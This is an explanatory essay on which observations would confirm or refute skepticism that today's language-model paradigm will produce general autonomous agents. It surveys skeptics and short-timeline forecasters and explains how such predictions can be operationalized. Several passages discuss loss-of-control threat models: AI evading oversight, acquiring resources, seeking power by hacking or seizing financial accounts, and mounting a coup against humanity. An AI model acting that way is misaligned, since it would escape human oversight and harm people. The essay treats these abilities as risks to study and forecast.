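# Signposts that would confirm or refute skepticism about current AI paradigms

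## What a signpost is and what the dispute is about

A *signpost* is an observation that someone names in advance as evidence for or against a view about where artificial intelligence is heading. Skeptics hold that the method behind today's leading AI systems will not produce general, autonomous agents unless researchers find new ideas. Others expect that it will, some of them within a few years. Which side is right affects how urgent safety work is, because such an agent could do great harm if it escaped human control. People on both sides have tried to say which future events would show them wrong.

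### The current paradigm

Developers first train a large language model on a large amount of text and other data. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Finally, they run the model as an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on what it finds. These three steps together are the *current paradigm*. *Paradigm skepticism* is the view that the paradigm will not produce general, autonomous agents without new ideas.

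The definition covers more than the bare model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a model that does the planning and surrounding software, the *scaffold*, that repeatedly turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back to it. A scaffold alone does not make a competent agent, and much of the skill of recent agents comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes a program can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, likewise finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computing power at the time of use. So an argument about what a text predictor can do, common in 2023, now addresses only one part of the system.

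### What a dangerous agent would need

The harm at the centre of the dispute is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) draws eight properties from published threat models, including agency, which it divides into autonomy, goal complexity and generality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a more practical list of abilities that could undermine control: acting and planning autonomously, evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, mounting cyberattacks, and doing AI research.

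Those are very different skills, so breadth matters. A system that excelled at hacking and failed at everything else could be useful to a criminal, but it would struggle to keep people from switching it off. To prevent that, a system would also have to work for long periods without a person correcting its mistakes, and adapt as people responded to what it did, because no training data contains those responses.

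In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for agency "weakly plausible". They use this grade to describe the strength and direction of the evidence, and distinguish it from a probability. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so neither assessment establishes much about the models of late 2026.

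Even if paradigm skepticism is correct, it is no reason to worry less about misuse, because a tool that finds software flaws for a human attacker is dangerous whether or not it could ever operate on its own.

### Three skeptical claims

People who doubt that AI will soon become dangerous tend to conflate three claims. Each is about a different point at which the danger would be stopped, and different evidence counts against each.

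The *reasoning claim* is that language models cannot reason or plan in situations unlike those in their training data. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from June 2024, sets out this claim and defines general reasoning as the ability to think precisely, step by step, and to apply that kind of thinking to something new. On the skeptical account, a model's apparent successes are small extensions of examples it has already seen, and it has seen so many that observers underestimate how far copying can go. The evidence at the time was that models did badly at rearranging blocks, at scheduling, and at visual puzzles that smart people find fairly easy. The claim matters for assessing danger because an AI that cannot arrange a meeting among several copies of itself is unlikely to carry out a coup.

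Even if the failures are real, they may not show a fundamental limit. The essay separates the questions of whether the limitation exists, whether larger models would overcome it, and, if not, whether scaffolds and tools could work around it. It also reports a rival explanation from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that models can take each step but do so unreliably. If a model errs on 5% of steps, and the errors are independent, it completes a 15-step task with probability $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$. With a 1% error rate, the probability is about 0.86. Ordinary progress would fix unreliability but might never fix an inability to plan, and the two look much alike from the outside. Mathematical results show that the architecture can in principle carry out general reasoning when it writes out intermediate steps, but they don't show whether training ever teaches it to do so.

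The essay's author has since become much less skeptical. A review added 18 months later notes that essentially all the specific evidence that had seemed most compelling stopped holding for leading models within four months. The author's later overview, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, reports seeing no fundamental architectural barrier and gives an 80% chance that language models will reach human-level performance at most cognitive tasks, provided progress continues as expected. This is one person's change of mind, but it is unusually well documented.

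The *new-ideas claim*, which is paradigm skepticism in the strict sense, is that language models can do a great deal but will not become general agents without some further discovery. *A Bear Case*, an essay from March 2025, argues for a strong version, in which no known way of improving AI suffices for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and language models in the 2030s will be only useful tools embedded throughout the economy. It argues that reinforcement learning produces reliable performance in fixed settings where answers are easy to check, but that this performance collapses outside them. It also argues that genuine agency requires staying on target after a task has grown far more complicated than anything the model memorised, and that models have improved little at this since the chatbots of 2022. If that is right, language models still lack the long-run autonomy and adaptability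 that a dangerous agent would need.

It doesn't follow that the danger is remote. *A Bear Case* itself expects someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and by default expects human extinction within a year of that. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presses the point with a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, by which something that has lasted $t$ years so far has an even chance of lasting another $t$. A standard form of the rule gives the probability of waiting at least $x$ more years as

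$$P(\text{wait} > x) = \frac{t}{t+x}.$$

The transformer, the design underlying language models, was nine years old in 2026. Setting $t = 9$ gives a median wait of nine years for the next advance of that size, and a 25% chance of seeing it within three. The estimate is crude because it rests on a single interval and assumes that one more advance of that size would be enough for AGI, which nobody knows. Still, given this estimate, "AGI is far off" does not follow from "language models are not enough" without a separate argument that new ideas will be slow to come.

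The *slow-deployment claim* is that capable AI systems will change the world gradually because they are hard to put to use. Its best-known proponents, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, restate it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it. Several slow stages separate the two: companies turn models into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws change, sometimes only after decades (air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology). Slow deployment also gives institutions many opportunities to intervene against dangers.

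Narayanan and Kapoor object to being called AI skeptics, with some justification, since their forecast does not depend on progress stalling. They told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change their minds about the forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their claim that advanced AI, once it exists, will spread slowly.

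The two camps nonetheless agree on a development that would undermine the slow-deployment claim. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, with several members of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own research and quickly surpasses human ability. They define *strong AGI* as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise and work autonomously at least as well as top humans, and can therefore do virtually everything people do. All of them accept that if developers build and deploy such a system within a decade, the result will not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scaling up language models in a laboratory can produce it, because they think it would have to learn from long contact with the real world. This doubt overlaps with the new-ideas claim, so the same evidence bears on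 both.

### What makes a signpost usable

People have to state a signpost before they know the result, and it must be clear what would count as meeting it. Otherwise, skeptics can cite any failure, and enthusiasts any success, as evidence for their view. The 2024 essay's later review complains that critics changed their criteria as models improved. *A Bear Case* concedes that the rest of its predictions may be void if AI "solves" mathematics, but it gives no way to tell when mathematics counts as solved.

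Forecasters deal with this by *operationalization*, which means turning a loose claim into a test or question whose outcome someone can judge. The written rules for judging it are the *resolution criteria*. They include a date, because without one a prediction that something will happen can never fail. *‘Operationalizable’ questions* describes a common check on the wording, the clairvoyance test. A question passes if a clairvoyant could give it a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would still have to ask what counts as decline.

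In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance, in which the more a question matters, the harder it tends to be to settle cleanly. He proposes asking a cluster of small questions, each of which shifts the odds on the large one a little. Before the results come in, each side states how likely every outcome would be if its own view were right and if its opponents' view were right, which gives a likelihood ratio. Each side also says how far the outcome would change its view. In the same discussion, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that separate events might never add up to the large conclusion. Tetlock conceded that they need not, and claimed only that they shift the balance of evidence toward one side.

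For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts and three forecasters with strong records which events would shift their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. One question, about AI that seeks power, resolves "yes" if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy a system after behaviour such as hacking or taking over financial accounts, at a cost above $5 million. Eight forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds, weighted by how likely they thought that answer was. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. With only eight forecasters, the exact multiple is unreliable, but the result suggests that popular questions are often poor signposts.

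### An invented example: "it can run a business"

Suppose a skeptic says, "I'll take this seriously when an AI can run a business." An operationalization might read:

> Before 1 January 2029, will an AI agent run a newly registered online shop for 180 consecutive days, starting with $10,000 and ending with at least $15,000 after all costs, including the agent's computing bill? No person may make a business decision for it. People may sign documents that legally require a human signature. An independent accountant must certify the final balance.

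Whether an AI can run an online shop is probably a precise enough question that someone who could see the future could answer it. But the skeptic had in mind a system that could open a restaurant, calm an angry landlord and survive a bad year, and the question no longer covers most of that. Online shops are also among the kinds of business that people have written about most, so a success would be good evidence of sustained autonomy but little evidence that the system can cope with the unfamiliar.

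*Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, lists other problems with questions, and nearly all of them apply here. The criteria are underspecified, since they don't settle whether an engineer who restarts the agent after a crash has made a business decision. They also allow spurious success, because customers might buy from the shop because an AI runs it, or a friendly investor might place one enormous order. (The guide's example is a question about deaths in the South China Sea that a warship could settle by accidentally running over a fishing boat.) The question could also resolve "no" for trivial reasons that reveal nothing about the AI's ability, such as payment companies banning AI-run shops or nobody paying for the audit. Finally, the profit threshold is arbitrary. If it were one dollar, the AI might reach it by luck, and if it were a billion, everyone would already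 agree on the answer.

Tighter drafting fixes some of this. One rule can exclude purchases by people who know about the experiment, and another can void the question if no one attempts it. The number of attempts needs a rule too, because one profitable shop out of five hundred is a different finding from one out of one. But no drafting restores the breadth of the original sentence. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, observes that the way people ask a question can largely determine how much they learn from the forecasts. It can also largely determine how much they learn from the result. The resolution criteria are therefore the first thing to read when a headline reports that AI has passed or failed some famous test.

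### The four signposts that recur

Four kinds of observation recur in the two sides' bets, forecasts and lists of conditions. All four appear in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025 that describes a slow and a fast path to AGI and discusses which differences between them an outsider could see.

Sustained autonomous operation means pursuing a goal for a long time without anyone stepping in to rescue the agent. On the essay's fast path, agents can follow a plan coherently while revising it, at first for periods that grow to several hours and look likely to reach months. Evaluators now measure part of this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it at a given success rate. Evidence about sustained operation is relevant mainly to the new-ideas claim.

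Planning in new situations tests the reasoning claim most directly, but outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so a puzzle that looks new may closely resemble problems in the training data. This is why invented problems are appealing as tests, as is messy work with no answer key, such as drafting a marketing campaign from a company's scattered internal files.

Learning on the job, or *continual learning*, means acquiring lasting skill and knowledge from experience after deployment. The essay's example is an AI that gets better at selling a particular product over 500 sales pitches. The blogger ezyang (2026) explains that this might be hard to shortcut because a human engineer builds up context by reading code, talking to people and finishing projects, and can only gain the experience of launching a feature by launching one. Many supporters of the new-ideas claim think continual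 learning is what current AI lacks. People disagree about whether notes and ever-longer memory in the scaffold count as a substitute.

Real-world deployment is the natural test of the slow-deployment claim. It is also a check on tests that overstate how useful AI systems are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between scores before release and usefulness afterwards. But deployment is the hardest of the four to interpret. Slow adoption might reflect regulation and habit, which would be little evidence about what AI can do. Or it might mean that the systems are too inflexible to step into a job as a new employee would, which would support the new-ideas claim as well. Adoption figures alone cannot separate these explanations, so a signpost of this kind has to record whether an organisation turned the AI down and, if so, why.

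## What skeptics say would change their minds

Prominent skeptics rarely state a dated, checkable condition for giving up their view. More often they say what language models lack, without explaining how anyone could tell if that changed. Some have changed their minds anyway, though not always because of the evidence they had said to watch for.

### Reliability and models of the world

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a system that gets a rule right only most of the time hasn't learned the rule. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses MathGLM, a small language model whose developers trained it on 50 million arithmetic records and reported that it could do without a calculator. It still made mistakes in multiplication. Marcus wrote that making 70% of free throws would be great, but 47,323 × 19,223 is always 909,690,029, and a close answer is still wrong. A system that had learned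 how to multiply could apply the procedure to any numbers, while one that had absorbed a great many examples would do well only near those examples. More examples would extend the range it handled well but wouldn't remove the limit.

Marcus thinks the cure is a *world model*, an internal record of the things in a situation and how they relate, which the system can consult and update. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, built from discrete symbols like those in algebra or computer code. The obvious evidence against him would be a language model that dealt dependably with unfamiliar situations and had no such thing. (He has also bet money on lists of tasks.)

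A result from September 2026 was harder to interpret. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs puzzle tests for AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of games it had not seen before, noting the positions and lengths of the parts and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and took the result as vindication. He said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

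Marcus can fairly claim to have been right about what good reasoning requires. But the result seems to count against skepticism about whether the current paradigm can produce it, unless OpenAI added some new ingredient, and Marcus himself complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. His remaining condition, robustness, has no threshold, so he and his critics could disagree about whether the same error rate meets it.

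Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, also says that language models lack a world model, but he means a different kind. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a machine that learns largely by watching the world, predicts the consequences of possible actions in an abstract form, and chooses among them by planning. He argues that text carries too little information about physical reality. He also applies the arithmetic of compounding errors to single words, arguing that if each word has an independent chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, long answers will almost always fail. This argument doesn't apply to a model that notices its mistakes and goes back to fix them, so agents that work coherently for hours are evidence against this version of his case.

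LeCun once made a prediction that anyone could check. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. LeCun kept his view, and he could do so consistently, because a correct sentence about a table need not come from the kind of world model he means. His favourite comparisons, such as the teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, show how large he thinks the gap between machine and human learning is, but they don't specify what a language model would have to do to change his mind.

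Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies automated planning, comes closer to building a test that could change his mind into his method. He holds that language models retrieve approximate matches to plans they have seen, and can neither construct a plan from rules nor reliably check one. So he replaces the meaningful words in planning problems, which should make no difference to a system that works from the rules. If a model solved these disguised problems without outside help, that would count against his view. He has always allowed that a model could plan well with help from an external program that checks each proposal and sends back the errors. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks moves that checker into the training process, and Kambhampati has described the resulting skill as the checker's knowledge absorbed by the model. That may be true,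 but it defends only a claim about models trained to predict text, and someone worried about dangerous agents has little reason to care where the skill came from.

### Learning something new

François Chollet, the software engineer who devised the ARC puzzles, looks for efficient learning rather than reliability at a known task. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much it practiced. Developers can achieve high skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data, so a high score may reflect their spending on data more than the system's intelligence. He therefore says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

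This condition is clearer than most, and because he stated it in advance, he isn't changing his standard when he replaces a beaten puzzle set with a new one. But no single result can satisfy it. Observers would recognise that AI had met it only after repeated attempts to write the next test had failed.

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described reaching a related view after spending over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own production work. He concluded that large companies weren't transforming themselves with AI because it was hard to get humanlike labor from it, not because their management was stodgy. He stressed that the models lacked continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* records that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with him, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual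 learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

That December, Patel (2025) also pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments, in which models learned to use a web browser or to write financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this would be pointless if a humanlike learner were close, since such a learner could pick up Excel at work. The argument is useful because outsiders can partly observe this spending. But it's weaker than it looks, because a company might pay for such training to sell products this year while expecting a better learner next year.

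### Two reversals

By the time Patel published that essay, programmers were starting to report experiences that didn't fit it. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and AI researcher. In October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents slop and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared the effect on the profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin attributes this shift mainly to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, which tens of thousands of programmers found could work on a substantial project unsupervised.

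Wiblin found no progress on any of the supposed blockers, such as continual learning or world models, that would explain this. His best explanation was that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had made mistakes less likely at each step, until delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself. Such a change can feel sudden because errors compound over a long task.

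Wiblin calls Karpathy's change of view a complete reversal, and on the usefulness of coding agents it was. But programming is the area where companies had trained their models hardest, and where a computer can most easily check the result. In his December message, Karpathy also described a powerful "alien tool", which is still some way from an autonomous worker. So the episode is strong evidence against the idea that agents need continual learning before they can be useful, but weaker evidence about whether *general* agents need it.

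Patel changed his forecast later and by more. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. One reason was mathematics, where AI had gone in about three years from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Another was evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of the company's own use of AI.

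Patel changed his mind for a reason other than continual learning, the ability he had told people to watch. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) maintained that models still lack basic learning abilities and are worse than humans at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, he said, but it can't be his video editor. He now thinks these gaps don't decide the matter, because an AI that excels at AI research could find the missing abilities itself. If he's right, continual learning is a late signpost, and AI might remain unable to learn a video editor's job until a year or so before it could do nearly every job.

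The route depends on AI research having goals that a computer can score. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of making AGI is defining a measure that systems can't game. Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters a new video game. He also pointed out that the transformer, which researchers invented to improve translation, turned out to be good at much else. His reply is stronger for text prediction, which gives a quick score, than for the abilities his video editor needs, which are slower and messier to measure.

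Others still expect slower progress, but their near-term predictions have become bold. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate in which Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI beyond any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Yet he expected that within a year AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

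### Progress in the wrong direction

Thane Ruthenis, who wrote *A Bear Case* on the forum LessWrong, has a theory that is unusually hard to refute early. He thinks language models are competent at problems whose solutions appear in their training data, and at very similar problems. Developers can add more of these problems indefinitely, so he expects models to keep improving in the same areas for as long as companies can supply more computing power and data, without heading toward AGI. He has said that even a model able to complete tasks that take a person a year might only be recombining solutions that people had already found.

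When a reader asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, he pointed to a list. According to a critic, it included finishing a Pokémon game on the first attempt, solving programming, and making humans unnecessary for decisions. The critic complained that any system that did these things would already be practically AGI. Another reader defended the list, arguing that people have often thought a task such as chess required general intelligence, then watched a narrow program do it. The defender concluded that only tests very close to AGI are safe, and accepted that nobody may therefore see AGI coming until the last moment.

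His earlier comments give a few ways to test his skepticism. When pressed to name something that models were not getting better at, he said scientific innovation, then conceded that they were probably improving but lagged far behind, and predicted that growth in computing power would run out before they caught up. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he called rapid progress indisputable and said he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, but left about a 20% chance that they would prove transformative or catastrophic.

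Ruthenis also made an exception in case AI solved mathematics, which he did not expect. An AI that settles a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours comes close to meeting that condition by the ordinary standards of March 2025, when he wrote it. A skeptic could still cite the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, but that is a narrower claim than Ruthenis's original one.

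Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, shared much of this outlook and chose a near-term test of it. He thought that long tasks require an agent to build a sophisticated model of the problem and that language models couldn't do this, so he expected the time horizons METR measures to stall between 4 and 16 hours. He bet on it against Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. He lost in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6's score settled the bet. Wyeth paid and admitted that the result surprised him, even though he had expected for months to lose. He said he now thought very short timelines more likely than not, mainly for reasons other than this measurement. He had already conceded that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could scale. He hasn't abandoned the whole theory, but he has changed his research plans.

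Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, bases his skepticism on theory, so no benchmark score would refute it on its own. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects superintelligence to come from a very different paradigm, closer to how the brain works. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, from March 2026, argues that a system trained to imitate a learner does not acquire the learner's ability to keep learning, however much text it can hold in view. The most natural counterexample would be a language model that kept learning on the job, but it would not refute his thesis, because Byrnes says the credit would belong to the code that collected new data and retrained the model in a loop. He leaves open whether such a system could work.

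He is more tentative about danger. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he says he is newly unsure whether language models, even if they aren't the most powerful possible kind of AI, might be powerful enough to launch a successful coup against humanity. He thought they weren't, but wouldn't discourage others from preparing for it. That question matters more for safety than where the learning comes from, and evidence about what agents can do bears directly on it.

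The Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* at least sets a date for its prediction. Readers can judge some of its reasons sooner, including the claim that progress from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4 to o3-mini was slow and incremental. If those reasons turn out to be wrong, readers can become less confident in the prediction before 2030.

### When AI would stop being normal

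Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the hardest to pin down, partly because they claim less than people suppose. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes their thesis as almost a tautology. Their core claim is that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, where better technical design can't remove them. They commit to this claim but to few predictions about AI's particular effects. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

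Narayanan and Kapoor have named two developments that would count against their view. The first appears in their joint essay in Asterisk with members of the *AI 2027* team. If developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". A model confined to a laboratory would not qualify, because they regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings. They think their framework might survive if strong AGI arrives later. No one could confirm that the condition had been met until strong AGI was already in use, and they have also argued that people might fail to recognise AGI even after the fact.

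The second is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor made this statement in a footnote to the guide, where they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong and say this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The main text seems to say the opposite, that the thesis holds even if AI improves itself, because such an AI would still run into external bottlenecks. The two are compatible. Write $W$ for "the thesis is wrong" and $R$ for "someone achieves recursive self-improvement". The footnote asserts the left-hand side of

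$$P(W \mid R) > P(W) \iff P(R \mid W) > P(R \mid \neg W),$$

which is equivalent to the right-hand side. Self-improvement is more probable if they are wrong than if they are right, so seeing it should raise anyone's estimate that they are wrong. They don't say by how much, and they deny that it is a crux for them. It would be a misreading to say that they promised to give up their view if AI began to improve itself.

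They also don't say what would count as achieving it. When they wrote the guide in 2025, they thought the field was nowhere close. A year later Anthropic reported, in figures that Patel cites, that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. That makes "nowhere close" harder to defend, although an AI that leads a quarter of the work inside a human organisation isn't improving itself unaided.

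Two of their predictions can be tested earlier. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The comparison is with people who have good tools, and especially with teams, so an AI that beat an unaided individual wouldn't refute either prediction. The tools may include AI, so the human side improves too.

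Narayanan and Kapoor may have planned the best test of their central claim themselves. They want to use their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that measures AI agents, to warn when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They treat such capability as necessary but not always sufficient for real-world impact. If agents reach that level in accounting, for example, and the profession changes slowly over many years, the delay supports their claim. If it changes within months, the external barriers were weaker than they thought. Patel disagreed with them in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismissing slow diffusion as an excuse for AI that lacked the abilities the work required. He has since become far more optimistic about what AI will soon be able to do, but such measurements could still show whether he or Narayanan and Kapoor better explained slow adoption.

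## What those who expect general agents predict, and how they have scored

People who expect general agents within a few years argue mostly from trends. AI has improved steadily on many measures, the obstacles that skeptics named haven't stopped it, and it has begun to speed up AI research. They have published far more forecasts with dates than the skeptics, so their record is easier to check.

### The argument from trends

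The argument draws on many tests, since a company could train its models to pass any single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 benchmarks in different fields. Wiblin reports that it rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Revenue is a separate check, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. In the first half of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualized rate of 700%.

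Nobody knows what score on such an index would correspond to a general agent, so trends alone can't give a date. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors avoid this problem in their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, by focusing on AI that does AI research. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company, then the rest of the research, and reaches superintelligence within about a year. Patel also expects AI to gain the abilities it still lacks this way.

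Wiblin says this might not work because a company that replaced its whole research staff with AI would still need chips for its experiments, and because the problems get harder over time. One researcher told him that some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet the field's progress has stayed roughly constant. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check improves performance on tasks it can't. If it helps little, AI could become superhuman at programming but remain mediocre at running a small business.

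Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes a more cautious case. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. In early March she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule out such automation soon, but she still thought it much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026.

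Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been making such forecasts longer than any of them. More than a decade ago he predicted human-level AI around 2028, and in 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he still gave it about even odds.

### What would count against it

*AI 2027* lays out a detailed trajectory, which its forecasters compare with events. If events follow the trajectory at a different speed, the forecasters stretch or compress the dates. Only events that take a different direction would refute the scenario. This makes it hard to refute, because slow progress only postpones it, although a long enough postponement would amount to the skeptics' forecast.

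The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, does name measures to watch. It says that at the end of 2026, the scenario has the top company earning $55 billion a year and AI making software research 1.9 times as fast. A matching trajectory from the project's original model has AI completing, with 80% reliability, programming tasks that take a person about three working weeks. The project also says that if nobody at the AI companies expected to automate coding by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think it won't happen by then. I expect this last signpost to appear slowly, since people who stop believing in a company's goal tend to leave.

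Wiblin's main counter-evidence is the gap between AI's performance on clean tasks and on messy ones, such as running a real shop. He calls it perhaps the only major thing he learned in 2026 that pointed to a later date. If the gap lasts, it would support the skeptics, but no common scale shows whether it is widening or closing. Legg told Patel that he would accept much the same test of AGI as Chollet's, so it counts against him if people keep finding ordinary mental tasks that AI fails.

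The forecasts most open to refutation are in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025). It gives a 65% chance of a drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027. By the end of 2028, it gives an 80% chance of a major breakthrough in continual learning and a 65% chance of AI running a business with at least ten employees and $10 million in revenue. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them missing would be $0.35 \times 0.20 \times 0.35 \approx 2.5\%$. They are surely correlated, so the real figure is higher, but Ren and Khoja would still find three misses hard to explain away.

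### Later, then sooner

A forecaster's *median* date for an event is the date by which they give it a 50% chance of having happened. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 when *AI 2027* was published that April, and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to January 2035 in January 2026.

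Kokotajlo moved his date early in 2025 because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that forecasts should allow extra time for the gaps between passing benchmarks and doing real work. By November he also thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario. Lifland moved his date after correcting errors in the team's model, and after a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Later results from a new model pushed his date back again.

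The authors had never been confident of 2027, which was their *mode*, the single most likely year. Several newspapers compared that mode with the new median and reported that the authors had given up on 2027, which exaggerated the change. Forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the mode. In a lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times, a median wait of $m$ years and a spread of $\sigma$ put the mode at $m e^{-\sigma^2}$ years. With $m = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, the most likely moment is only 2.6 years away. The newspapers' confusion is understandable, since Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing.

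In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an *Automated Coder*, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that METR's time horizons had been growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also made a judgment call, cutting the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by $4 \log_2 3 \approx 6$ months, a sizable part of the shift in his median.

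In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on *uplift*, meaning how many times faster people work with AI than without it. Suppose that uplift is now $u_0$, that the excess over 1 doubles every $d$ months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $u_A$. The wait in months is

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{u_A - 1}{u_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's estimates were $u_0 = 2$, $d = 5$ and $u_A = 20$, which give 21 months, or about May 2028. But nobody has good measurements of $u_0$, the present uplift. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. With the other estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave dates similar to those from time horizons and from revenue. He and his coauthors admit that they may have leaned unconsciously toward inputs that confirmed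 their views, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

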